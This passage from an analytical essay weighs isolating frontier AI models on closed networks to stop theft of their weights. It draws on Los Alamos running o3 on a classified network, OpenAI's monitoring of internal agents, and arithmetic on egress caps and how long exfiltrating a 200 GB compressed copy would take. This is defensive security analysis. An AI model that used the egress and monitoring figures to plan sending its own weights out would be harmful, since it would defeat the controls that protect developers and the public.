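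Demand was immediately overwhelming, according to Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory. He told Vox he was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on the model. About a year into the partnership, the laboratory reported that use had increased. Neither source measures how much more work scientists got done, but the scientists evidently found the model worth using without an internet connection.

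Even there, moving Venado to the classified network cut off a number of unclassified research projects, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. If an AI developer with a single large cluster isolated it for one model, every project that needed outside connections would likewise have to move to other machines.

The classified network mainly protects the laboratory's nuclear data, and it also makes that copy of o3 hard to steal. But OpenAI had offered o3 to ChatGPT users since April 2025, before the briefcases arrived. A thief who wanted the weights had no reason to attack a nuclear weapons laboratory when the same model was on internet-connected servers.

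Los Alamos also already had classified buildings, guards, cleared staff and scientists used to working on closed networks, all of which a developer would lack. Its scientists needed a finished model, whereas a developer's researchers want to change theirs every day. Venado is therefore good evidence that people can use an isolated model productively, but weak evidence that a company could develop one in isolation.

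### Isolation before release

Before a model's release, the least-protected copy matters less because the developer can still decide where every copy goes. The developer could run a new model on an isolated cluster that staff access from special terminals, as scientists access Venado, and move it to public servers only on release day.

According to OpenAI's statements, Astra was capable enough to cause concern by August 7, and OpenAI was still preparing to release it on September 1, so this period lasted at least 25 days. The full period was longer, because the model existed before the tests. In August, Anthropic was also using its unreleased Model 2 internally. Mistral left no gap with Large 4, whose public preview opened before training ended. Three cases are too few for a useful average, but weeks seem more typical than years.

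Developers use such models internally while they wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own safeguards. OpenAI monitors internal coding agents and long-running sessions, and since August 7 has monitored everything Astra does with tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work, which is a substantial amount if internal use is heavy. Anthropic's policy requires its public risk reports to cover any internal model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research. Neither company has published how many tokens its staff and agents use, so outsiders cannot tell how much work isolation would disrupt.

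The benefit depends on how long a stolen model would stay ahead of what anyone can download. Suppose a thief could steal the 1 TB model at the start of the period before release, and that an open model matches it some months after release. If isolation forces the thief to wait for release day, the thief's lead shrinks:

| Time before release | Open model catches up after release | Thief's lead without isolation | Thief's lead with isolation | Reduction |
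|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 3 months | 115 days | 90 days | 22 percent |
| 25 days | 6 months | 205 days | 180 days | 12 percent |
| 3 months | 3 months | 180 days | 90 days | 50 percent |
| 3 months | 6 months | 270 days | 180 days | 33 percent |

For a model like Astra, isolation before release would thus remove only roughly an eighth to a fifth of the thief's lead. But the days before release may matter more than the days after it. A model that finds unknown security flaws is most dangerous before defenders have had a chance to use it. OpenAI says it wants defenders to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, but a thief with an early copy could start looking for them first. A rival developer would also gain most from seeing the model before its release.

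The table also assumes that open models catch up at the skill that made a model worth isolating. They may match its average score on public tests while remaining well behind at that skill. The thief's lead would then last longer, and isolating the model for only the first few weeks would remove an even smaller share of that lead.

One advantage of a short period before release is that the egress limit can be much looser. To keep a thief from sending out a 200 GB compressed copy within 25 days, the developer needs a cap below 8 GB a day. With a cap of 2 GB a day, the theft would take 100 days, and the model could still send out 500,000 answers a day of a thousand tokens each. Even an automated laboratory with 10,000 copies of the model could stay within that cap, since it would send out about 1.7 GB of compressed answers a day.

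Release ends most of this protection, because a public service needs a much higher cap. A thief sending out 2 GB a day would have 50 GB of the compressed copy by day 25 and need only the remaining 150 GB. The developer can make those pieces less useful by releasing a later version of the weights or, as Greenblatt suggested, by shuffling the neurons before release.

Delaying the release would extend the protection, but a company that earns money from customers can rarely wait long. Isolation by model is therefore more useful for a model the developer plans to keep internal for many months, such as one that does AI research, which is the main use case for the SL5 draft's enclaves. Such a model could stay isolated for its whole useful life, but the developer would give up the income from selling access to it.
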